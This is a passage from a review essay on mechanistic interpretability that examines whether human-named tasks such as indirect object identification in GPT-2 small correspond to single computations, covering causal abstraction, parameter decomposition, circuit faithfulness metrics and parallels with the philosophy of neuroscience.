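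Together, these studies rule out the most extreme version of the view, in which the circuit for any task would work for any other. They are consistent with a milder version, in which nearly all tasks share a large part of the computation and the rest is specialized in ways that only sometimes match human-defined tasks.

### Units found without task labels

All of these studies begin with tasks that people have named, so even when they show that a label fits badly, they can't easily show what would fit better. Other researchers look for divisions in the model first, without using the labels. The attempts to sort prompts within a single task, such as that of Rai and colleagues, are a limited form of this approach.

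An early example is *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). They proposed that a model's ability consists of many small, discrete skills, which they call quanta. Training would add the most useful ones first, and because there are so many, overall performance would improve smoothly even though each skill arrives abruptly. To look for quanta, they calculated a gradient for each of many next-token predictions. A gradient lists how much the error on that prediction would change if each parameter of the model changed slightly. Two predictions that rely on the same parameters should have similar gradients, so they measured

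similarity(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (|gᵢ| |gⱼ|)

where gᵢ is the gradient for prediction i, and grouped the predictions with a standard clustering algorithm. A unit here is a group of predictions that seem to depend on the same parameters.

One group, found in a very small Pythia model, contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, a task that people had already named, across many kinds of documents. Another group contained predictions of line breaks in text whose lines are all about the same length. The model needs this skill because of how its training text was formatted, and few researchers would have thought to make a dataset for it. Many other groups were much narrower, each containing predictions of a single token in similar contexts. The method is limited because it sorts predictions without identifying the mechanism behind each group, and because the researcher chooses how many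 groups there are.

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) look for units in the model's activity. They argue that a human-written list of skills applies the same categories to every model, although different models may organise the same material differently. They ran Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on 50,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, they joined the activity from all layers into one vector and averaged it over the tokens. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They treat each direction as a unit and its two ends as two skills.

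In Llama, the solutions at one end of the first direction were mostly step-by-step calculus, and those at the other end were conceptual arguments about discrete objects such as graphs. Qwen's first direction also had calculus at one end, but the other end had proofs about winning strategies in games. This difference partly supports the claim that each model has its own divisions, though many mathematicians would also recognise Llama's first division.

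Kang and colleagues selected 25,000 solutions from one end of a promising direction and trained the model further on them. The resulting models solved more problems than models trained on data chosen by human-defined skills, with gains of up to 20% on one set of test problems and 41% on a harder one. Adding one of these directions to the model's activity as it worked also improved its results somewhat. In a separate test of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, families of prompts with quite different text produced heavily overlapping activity in the model.

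It is less clear whether such a direction is a unit of computation. Averaging over a whole solution captures the solution's topic and its author's style, and a model could represent a topic without using a separate procedure for it. Principal component analysis also forces the directions to be at right angles, whatever the model does. The directions' usefulness for choosing training data is good evidence that they track something real in the model, but they could be tracking subject matter.

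Parameter decomposition looks for the units in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They split a network's weights W into pieces

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

and trained the pieces to meet three conditions. They have to add up to the original weights, only a few of them should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A unit is one such piece. It can spread over several layers, and two pieces can overlap in the same neuron or head, so the method doesn't assume that heads and blocks are the natural parts of a network.

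The researchers tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network squeezes five input values into two numbers and then reconstructs the five. The method recovered one piece of the network for each input value, although all five values share the same two internal numbers. These pieces matched human categories, but the researchers had built those categories into the problem.

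Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the approach more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each of which reads a single direction and writes a single direction. A small auxiliary network estimates how much each piece matters on a given input. During training, they randomly weaken the pieces estimated not to matter and check that the output stays the same. This is a stricter test than deleting all of those pieces at once, because the output has to stay the same under many different partial deletions. Someone still has to decide which pieces belong together as one mechanism. As with the earlier method, the demonstrations were on toy networks, so they provide little evidence about whether a language model's pieces would correspond to tasks such as IOI.

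### Naming and checking the units

A sceptic can object that these methods still use human categories, only at a later stage. Kang and colleagues interpreted their directions by asking GPT-5 to summarise the texts at each end, and it did so in terms from the mathematics curriculum. Michaud and colleagues recognised number sequences by reading the examples in the group. Braun and colleagues had a list of correct answers for their toy networks. If researchers need a human category to say what a unit does, and trust the unit only once it matches one, then the model's "own" units look like the same human labels, found less directly.

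Part of the reply is that describing a unit with a category is different from using the category to find it. A badly chosen label spoils the circuit itself in the standard procedure, where the label comes first, but it does not change a unit that is named only after it is found. For example, Kang and colleagues chose training data by each solution's score along a direction. They did not use GPT-5's summary to make that choice, so a wrong summary would not have changed the trained model.

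Researchers can also test a proposed unit without naming it. If two predictions belong to the same group, damaging the parameters that one depends on should also damage the other. If a piece of the weights is irrelevant on some input, removing it should not change the output on that input. Researchers can check both claims on new text. Line breaks in fixed-width text are a small example of what this approach can find that a search starting from a list of known tasks would have missed.

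The reply is less convincing about which units matter. Kang and colleagues picked their best directions by training briefly on 1,000 examples from each of 20 skills and seeing which helped. They validated this shortcut on MATH-500, a human-made benchmark, where it predicted the results of full training with a correlation of 0.73. They had analysed only mathematics solutions, so the directions could only divide up mathematics, and a collection of poems would have produced a different first direction.

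The units a method finds also depend on human-chosen settings unrelated to tasks, such as the number of clusters or how strongly complex pieces are penalized. Changing these settings can split one unit into several or merge several into one. Researchers therefore need a good reason for their choice of unit size before concluding that units are smaller than tasks. Such a reason could be that the same units reappear under a range of settings, or that larger units predict the effects of ablation less accurately.

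Anyone who wants to change how a model handles harmful requests still needs the word "refusal" to decide which units to alter and to check the result. But they can correct a label used this way without redefining the units.

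## What makes two computations the same

The views described so far differ partly on what happens inside models and partly on what counts as the same computation. *Demystifying Variance* compares circuits by the edges they share, Bayat Makou and colleagues test whether one circuit can stand in for another, and Franco and colleagues compare the signals that pass between heads. These methods can give opposite answers about whether a model performs the same computation on two prompts, and each answer can be correct by its own criterion.

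### Four criteria for two sentences

The correct next word is "Mary" for both "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Mary" is the first name in one prompt and the second in the other. The table compares how GPT-2 small handles the two prompts under four criteria of sameness.

| Criterion | What has to match | Verdict |
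|---|---|---|
| Input-output relation | The rule that links prompts to answers | Same |
| Algorithm | The intermediate steps and what each depends on | Same if name order is a variable in one procedure, different if each order has its own procedure |
| Components | The heads and blocks that matter | Largely the same |
| Signals | What the components pass to one another | Different, at least at one name mover |

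Under the coarsest criterion, two computations are the same if they give the same output for every input. When GPT-2 small completes a prompt with the name that occurs once, it does the same computation as any short program that prints that name. The result also depends on the choice of prompts, because "print the name that occurs once" and "print the name that comes first" give the same outputs if the correct name always comes first.

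Requiring two computations to use the same components is too strict a test of sameness in some cases and too lax in others. In Pythia-160M, some heads took over from others during training while the steps of the algorithm stayed the same, but by this criterion the computation would be new. A head that does different things in two kinds of prompt would, by the same criterion, be doing the same computation in both.

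Comparing signals is the finest criterion, but used alone it separates computations that should count as the same. The signal for "Mary" has to differ from the signal for "Anne", yet nobody would conclude that the model has a separate computation for each name. To decide which differences matter, a researcher has to know which signals are different values of the same variable, and that already requires a description of the algorithm.

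If a computation is defined by what the model works out and from what information, then two computations are the same when they use the same algorithm, and the other three criteria provide evidence about the algorithm. The algorithm is also the only one of the four criteria that leaves it unclear whether the model performs the same computation on the two sentences. Researchers can't identify an algorithm from a model's answers or from a list of attention heads, so they need a way to test a proposed algorithm against what happens inside the network.

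### Causal abstraction in a small network

Causal abstraction provides a formal test of whether a network and a simple algorithm perform the same computation. The two must respond alike to matching interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the test with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

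Let the four objects be numbers x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. One algorithm sets B₁ to "match" if x₁ = x₂, sets B₂ to "match" if x₃ = x₄, and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Another algorithm stores the first number in a variable P, then works out the answer in one step from P and the other three numbers. Both are right on all 16 possible inputs, so we can't tell them apart by their answers.

Now take a network with four hidden units, simplified from the one that Geiger and colleagues use:

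h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) + max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

The answer is "yes" when y is 0. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't. So h₃ is 1, the other hidden units are 0, and y is 1, which means "no".

One hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together carry B₁, and another is that they carry P. An interchange intervention tests these hypotheses by running the network on 0, 0, 1, 0 while giving h₁ and h₂ the values they have on some other input. A researcher can use each algorithm to predict the result by making the matching replacement in it.

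| Other input | Inserted h₁, h₂ | Network's answer | Predicted if they carry B₁ | Predicted if they carry P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | no | no | yes |

The first intervention fits both hypotheses, and the second rules out P. If h₁ and h₂ carried the first number, inserting a 1 would have turned the first pair into 1, 0. Neither pair would then have matched, so the answer would have been "yes".

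In general, let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ a translation from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω translates,

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i)

Here τ maps "h₁ equals h₂" to a match in the first pair and "y equals 0" to "yes". The network and the algorithm rarely agree after every intervention, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of interventions after which both give the same answer.

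Trained networks seldom keep a variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the puzzle, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm that compares pairs. They found a match after rotating the space of a layer's activity so that each new coordinate mixed many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search trains the rotation until swapping a chosen set of the new coordinates has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

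To apply this test to the two sentences about Mary and John, suppose part of GPT-2 small's activity records the position where the repeated name first appeared. If one algorithm covers both name orders, moving that activity from either sentence into the other should make the model answer "John", and a single mapping should work in both directions. Wang and colleagues came close to this test when they reversed the position signal from the S-inhibition heads, which pushed the model towards the wrong name. But they reported an average over their sentences, which doesn't show whether the intervention works equally well in each direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to rare and common words by intervening across frequency bands.

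### Several algorithms for one task

An interchange accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret, because the algorithm might be right about most inputs, or it might be a misleading description that often agrees with the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by using different algorithms to describe the network on different inputs.

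Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it perfectly added three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, giving 1,000 possible inputs. They then wrote seven simple algorithms, each with one intermediate variable, which was one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. The algorithm that uses the sum of all three is trivial, because it implies only that the model arrives at the answer.

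At each layer, they searched for each variable in a 256-dimensional part of the residual stream. They could find X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, every non-trivial algorithm was partly accurate. Among the two-number sums, X + Y did best, probably because GPT-2 small processes text from left to right and can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y.

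A combined causal model joins several algorithms M¹ to Mᵏ that have the same inputs and outputs. It divides the inputs into groups Δ₁ to Δₖ, and on an input in group Δⱼ only the variables of Mʲ are active. For example, a combined model could add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. With Mᵏ as the trivial algorithm, the strength of the combined model is

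strength = 1 − (number of inputs in Δₖ) / (number of all inputs)

Strength is the share of inputs for which the model specifies intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues call interchange accuracy "faithfulness", which differs from the faithfulness of a circuit. There is a trade-off between strength and accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect accuracy but a strength of 0, while assigning every input to one substantial algorithm gives a strength of 1 and whatever accuracy that algorithm has.

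To choose the groups, the researchers ran interchange interventions between all pairs of inputs. A pair scored 1 if the intervention worked in both directions, 0.5 if it worked in only one, and 0 if it worked in neither. For each algorithm, they started with the inputs that scored best overall and added more as long as the average score within the group met a threshold. They kept the algorithm that covered the most inputs, then repeated the process on the remaining inputs.

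In layer 7 of the addition model, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than any of their members alone when the required accuracy was 90% or higher. At 80%, single algorithms covered just as many.

The second task was to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not True and False)". A model can work from the inside out, or first push the outer "not" inwards, turning "not (A and B)" into "(not A) or (not B)". In layer 10, when 100% accuracy was required, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs. One combination, which used the first truth value on some inputs and that value after its own "not" on others, covered 75%. Another, which used the presence of that "not" on some inputs and the first value after both the inner and the outer "not" on others, covered 88%. When only 80% accuracy was required, every algorithm covered all the inputs.

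These combinations are weaker evidence of several computations than they may seem. If a model represents Y in layer 7 on some inputs and X + Y on others, it may be carrying out one procedure that has progressed further on some inputs than on others. Pîslar and colleagues describe their algorithms as different points in a computational process. The procedures would differ if the model added X and Y first on some inputs and Y and Z first on others.

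The way the groups are formed also favours high scores, because they are chosen using the same interventions that determine the accuracy, and interventions between groups aren't counted. If a group has only one input, the only possible intervention changes nothing, so any algorithm that gives the right answer passes. A combination of two algorithms that covers 88% of the inputs is therefore much stronger evidence than a combination of twenty with the same coverage.

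Still, the formalism gives an exact meaning to the claim that one task covers several computations. It means that no single substantial algorithm covers the task's inputs at a given accuracy, but a few different algorithms, each with its own group of inputs, together do. For IOI, one algorithm would cover the sentences with the right name first, and another would cover those with the right name second. The second algorithm would have a variable, such as "second item in a pair", that the first lacks. The competing claim is that one algorithm with a position variable is just as accurate on all the sentences.

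A combined causal model is itself a causal model that follows one of several branches depending on the input. The same network can therefore be described as performing two computations or one computation with two branches, so it is more useful to ask how much the branches have in common. If they share a variable, moving its value from a sentence that one branch handles to a sentence that the other handles should produce the answer the causal model predicts.

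### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions can separate algorithms only if there are limits on the translation between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such limits, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under a few conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
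- Each layer's activity still identifies the input exactly.
- Some state of each layer can produce every possible answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, a flexible enough mapping can identify the network's input from a layer's activity, calculate the value the algorithm's variable should have, and set the layer to a new state that leads to the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

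They also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice. For IOI, they used an algorithm with one variable, the order of the names. It answers with the second name if the first is repeated, and with the first name if the second is repeated. Using a neural network as the mapping, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Pythia-410M began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps of training, but their most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout training. A linear mapping was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. A researcher using a flexible mapping could therefore conclude that a network has a variable for name order when it has learned nothing.

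On the puzzle with two pairs, however, even the flexible mapping reached only about 50% for the rival algorithm that stores the first object. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their mapping.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, on the assumption that models encode their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues say they know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that plays a causal role and is encoded non-linearly, though there are examples in small recurrent networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also find the linear mapping's results in Pythia-410M suggestive, because they improve as the model does, but concede that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings.

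*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also make a model seem to use a variable for a task when it does not. Suppose one direction in a model's activity separates sentences with male subjects from those with female subjects, and another determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. If a mapping combines the two directions into one coordinate, a researcher can change the verb's number by swapping "gender", although the model never uses gender to choose that number. The researchers call such a variable a parasite feature.

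The researchers produced a parasite feature in Pythia-1B by training a mapping on a nonsense rule in which "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". The mapping was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. The interventions had a strong effect on held-out sentences. Rotations alone worked less well here, but the researchers prove that rotations can also create parasite features under stricter conditions.

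Another test looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable that a researcher might well expect the model to use. Adding 27 and 64 involves a carry and adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so moving the second sum's carry value into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible mapping found one in layer 20. When the researchers removed the two dimensions that held it, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. They could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

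The small drop isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for a missing part, and Llama may represent the carry non-linearly. The geometry is better evidence. In both cases, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction controlled the answer. Training the same kind of mapping on ordinary subject-verb agreement produced a single direction that did both.

This continues an older dispute, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues review. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can appear to work by exploiting directions that have no effect in normal operation. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may lie partly along such directions, so using them doesn't by itself invalidate a result. *Parasite Features* shifts the objection to whether the two directions are related in the model's own processing.

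### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues and compare it with arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle in the 1980s and 1990s that, under a loose definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements any computation. In Geiger and colleagues' view, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can fit to it, because a researcher can use the mapping to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but few of these algorithms explain anything.

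Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the puzzle with two pairs. One of its variables records whether the first pair matches, but nothing in the circuit uses it. Another variable computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Together, the two variables determine whether the second pair matches, so a mapping can recover both B₁ and B₂. On the liberal definition, the circuit therefore checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Many people would deny this, but Geiger and colleagues think these people are really denying that the description is a good explanation.

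On this account, a good explanation predicts what a system will do in untested cases. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows, once they can tell up from down. If they fail, they have only learned to recognise matches within a narrow range of objects. Similarly, a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two others should be able to do the same in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would succeed on such variants.

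Testing a mapping on new inputs is a good check on the most flexible mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that their mapping for indirect object identification (IOI) failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't occurred in training. A variable for name order that works only for familiar names is a product of the mapping rather than part of the model's computation.

This is a weaker answer to parasite features, since interventions on them worked on held-out sentences. A direction that separates male from female subjects will also separate many new ones, whether or not the model uses it to choose a verb. Geiger and colleagues also expect good explanations to use representations that are native to the system, which would exclude parasites, but they leave open how to tell in general which representations are native. Matching under interchange interventions is therefore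 necessary but not sufficient for two prompts to share an algorithm.

The same caution applies to the results of Pîslar and colleagues. They used rotations, which limits how far the mapping can produce a match by itself. But on the logic task, they searched for variables in 256 dimensions with only 64 possible inputs, so they had few new inputs that could reveal a bad mapping.

### Lumping and splitting in neuroscience

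Philosophers of science debated what makes two mechanisms the same before researchers looked for circuits in language models. One influential account defines a natural kind, such as a species or a mental disorder, as a cluster of properties that occur together because of an underlying mechanism. Scientists could then decide whether two cases belong to the same kind by checking whether they have the same mechanism.

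Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, objects that deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins, depends partly on convention. He thinks this dependence cannot be eliminated. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a blog essay that partly defends the account, quotes his remark that one can "lump or split the same putative kind in different ways", depending on the mechanism one consults. The sentences about Mary and John fit this description, since a researcher who consults the list of important heads will lump them together, while one who consults the signals at the name mover will split them.

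*The multiplicity of experimental protocols* (Sullivan, 2009) raises a related problem in research on learning and memory, where laboratories use many different procedures. If one laboratory trains rats in a few long sessions and another in many short ones, both may report on "spatial memory" without having studied the same process. Sullivan argues that this challenges both philosophers who expect neuroscience to reduce psychology to lower-level processes and those who expect it to integrate findings from several levels. Circuit research has the same problem when two studies of IOI use different corrupted prompts.

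Neuroscientists also debate which mental functions to look for, a question often called cognitive ontology. Terms such as "attention" and "working memory" come from psychology and ordinary speech, and one brain region is often active in tasks with quite different names. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that a laboratory science becomes stable as its theories, instruments and data come to fit one another. Sullivan's *Understanding stability in cognitive neuroscience through Hacking's lens* draws on this account to examine why research on rodent behaviour has remained unstable and disunified.

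That kind of stability wouldn't prove a category is real. Circuit researchers who adjust a dataset until its circuit makes sense are also making their data fit their theory. They may find a clear, repeatable "IOI circuit" because they removed the sentences the model handles differently.

The comparison with neuroscience has limits, because language models are easier to experiment on. Two laboratories can't test their procedures on the same rat in the same state, but two research groups can run all their prompts on identical copies of GPT-2 small. They can also copy internal states from runs on one group's prompts into runs on the other's. Geiger and colleagues point out that only computing power limits what researchers can observe and change in a network. Researchers can therefore often test whether two procedures engage the same variable in a model, while neuroscientists may have to argue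 about it.

### Purpose and fact

If the answer is partly conventional, whether two computations are the same depends to some extent on why someone is asking. Geiger and colleagues hold that good explanations suit the aims and background knowledge of the people who use them. They argue that people rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already seen, because researchers observe a small sample of what a system does, they may want to predict how it will change with further training, and most tasks have no fixed list of instances.

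Different aims call for different criteria. To predict how GPT-2 small will handle a sentence that repeats both names, one needs to know the algorithm. To disable a behaviour by ablating heads, one needs to know the components, because two routes through different heads require two ablations even if they carry out the same steps. Individual heads can't be the criterion for comparing separately trained models, because head 9 in layer 9 of one model has no particular counterpart in the other.

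Researchers choose the algorithm, the permitted mappings, the range of prompts and the required accuracy to suit their purpose. Once those choices are fixed, whether an intervention succeeds depends on the model. Two researchers who make the same choices should therefore get the same result, whatever they hoped to find. If they make different choices, one can report a single computation where the other reports two, and both can be right.

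Some judgments about whether two computations are the same also hold for a wide range of purposes. It is hard to think of a purpose for which copying and recall would count as one computation in the small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on both. Rai and colleagues' three variants of sequence completion have interchangeable circuits, so anyone who wanted to treat them as different computations would need some other reason.

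## Which experiments can decide, and what claims they support

After defining "the same computation", a researcher still needs an experiment for which the views predict different results. The table shows what each of the four views predicts for six kinds of evidence when the researcher divides a task's prompts into two groups, for example by name order or by wording.

| Evidence | One computation | Several computations | Interchangeable circuits | No division by task |
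|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average faithfulness of one circuit | High | High | High | High |
| Edge overlap between the groups' circuits | High | Low | Low, but no lower than between repeated searches on one group | No higher than between different tasks |
| Transfer between the groups | Both directions | Fails in at least one direction | Both directions | Both directions, and to some other tasks |
| Ablating what only one group's circuit contains | Similar effect on both groups | Harms that group and spares the other | Little effect, because other routes remain | Harms some other tasks too |
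| Swapping internal states between the groups | Works | Fails, though it works within each group | Works | Works, also between tasks that share an operation |
| Errors on new variants | One algorithm predicts them | Each group has its own pattern | One algorithm predicts them | Tasks that share a part fail together |

The first row is the same throughout, so average faithfulness, the usual evidence for a circuit, can't decide between the views. Edge overlap is also a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. In the 136 pairs of variants that Rai and colleagues compared, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

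The first and third views both assume a single computation and differ mainly on how many circuits can represent it. So only the last four kinds of evidence can show whether a label covers several computations.

### Good averages and single prompts

Averages can also hide how badly a circuit does on particular prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders measured the published IOI circuit in several reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads, which fits the proposed circuit better, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were also systematically higher when the right name came second in the sentence than when it came first. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that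 no two matched in every respect.

They argue that the ablation partly defines the task, just as the corrupted prompt does. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to supply the information that a name should come next, while if the ablated activity is replaced with its average, the circuit only has to choose between the names.

Scores varied from prompt to prompt even when the method stayed fixed. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

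Part of this spread comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fully ablated model favours neither name, so faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. On one prompt the full model favours the right name by 4.0 logits and the circuit by 3.0, for a faithfulness of 0.75. On another the full model favours it by 0.1 and the circuit by 0.9, for a faithfulness of 9. The circuit is closer to the full model on the second prompt, 0.8 logits away rather than 1.0, even though its score there is much further from 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.95/2.05, or 0.95, while averaging the two scores gives 4.9.

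*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that the extreme scores are mostly of this kind. The researchers found a separate circuit for every prompt, so no other prompt could distort it, but the scores still fluctuated. For one agreement prompt, a 31-edge circuit missed a perfect score by 0.27, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. The worst scores occurred mainly on prompts where the full model's preference was close to zero, and on those prompts the gap between circuit and model, before division, tended to be small.

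That accounts well for the outliers, but it can't account for failures found with measures that don't divide by the model's preference. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used one such measure, KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. It ran each of three published circuits on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and looked for the worst cases. The greater-than circuit did best, with an average divergence of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

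For the IOI circuit, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences but become active in these romantic ones.

The size of these figures depends partly on the test. Wang and colleagues built their circuit to choose between two names, but KL divergence covers every possible next word. The test also paired clean and corrupted prompts at random, so the object and the place changed along with the names. A third circuit predicts the name of a function's next argument in the documentation of a computer program. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which contained an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. The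 choice of corrupted prompt could be as much at fault as the circuit.

### Whether a circuit makes the model's mistakes

The newest work on single prompts tests whether a circuit gives the wrong answer where the model does. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 IOI sentences, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong. The published circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 in their test. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on the remaining 84.8% of the sentences the model got wrong.

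Circuits from automated searches did little better when the researchers ablated with average activity. They reproduced 11% to 42% of the errors, even though the searches were designed to match the model's whole output, not just the right answer. The best circuit needed 6,498 edges.

One explanation for the difference is that the model chooses wrong answers by a narrow margin, so any small disturbance can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers given by an equally narrow margin. The difference persisted for every IOI circuit, so narrow margins don't fully explain it.

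To find what the published circuit lacks, they then restored omitted attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, making 63 additions, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. It reproduced 75% of the 225 errors, up from 14%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29% of the errors and at most 41%. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20%.

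Much of the missing influence came from the object. The researchers replaced the information that the added heads retrieve from the object's position with information from the same sentence, but with "snack" as the object. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 additional errors that the larger circuit reproduced. Holding the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed removed the correction in 68 of those 107 cases. The object therefore affects these heads, which normally steer the model away from the repeated name. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's findings on romantic objects well, although nobody has yet shown which property of an object matters.

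In this case, failures on single prompts give little or no support to the view that one label covers several computations. The additions to the circuit mostly changed what the known heads received, and those heads then chose the wrong name. This looks more like one computation with an incomplete description than a second method. However, the traces cover only errors that the larger circuit reproduced, so the remaining quarter could have another cause.

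### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced judgments about what counts as a good score with statistical tests. They defined three strict ones:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
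- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

Two circuits that researchers had written as programs and compiled into small transformers passed all three tests. The other four circuits came from trained models. An induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the tests of independence and minimality, the documentation circuit passed only the test of minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit without much loss of faithfulness.

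The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.01 logits below the model would therefore fail, while one that scored 3 logits too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the other half would pass.

Two milder tests compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of other edges. So these circuits are not arbitrary, though they fall short of the ideal.

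The damage from removing a circuit is hard to interpret as a measure of how much of the mechanism the circuit contains. Shi and colleagues found that replacing the activity of the IOI or greater-than circuit with activity from corrupted prompts did more harm than replacing the entire model's activity in the same way. The effect disappeared when they set activity to zero instead, and they conclude that such damage is not enough to judge a circuit by.

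The five tests take a dataset as given and check whether a circuit describes the model well on it. None of them compares one group of prompts with another, so a circuit that combined two mechanisms could pass them all. It would match the model, leave no part of either mechanism behind when removed, and contain no useless edges.

### A worked transfer test

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model handles IOI differently in statements ("... John gave a drink to") and questions ("... did John give a drink to"). The researcher finds one circuit for statements and one for questions, then runs each circuit on new prompts of both kinds. The numbers in this example are invented.

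| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on statements | Faithfulness on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Questions | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Each column compares two circuits on the same prompts. The statement circuit scores 0.02 lower than the question circuit on questions (0.86 versus 0.88), and the question circuit scores 0.03 lower than the statement circuit on statements (0.87 versus 0.90). To measure the noise, the researcher repeats the search on fresh statements and finds that these circuits lose up to 0.05 on one another's prompts. Both shortfalls are smaller than 0.05, so both circuits transfer.

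The result supports the claim that the model processes statements and questions in much the same way. It doesn't show that the model has a single method for IOI. If the model uses a different mechanism for each name order, and both groups contain both orders, each group's circuit will include both mechanisms and transfer perfectly to the other group.

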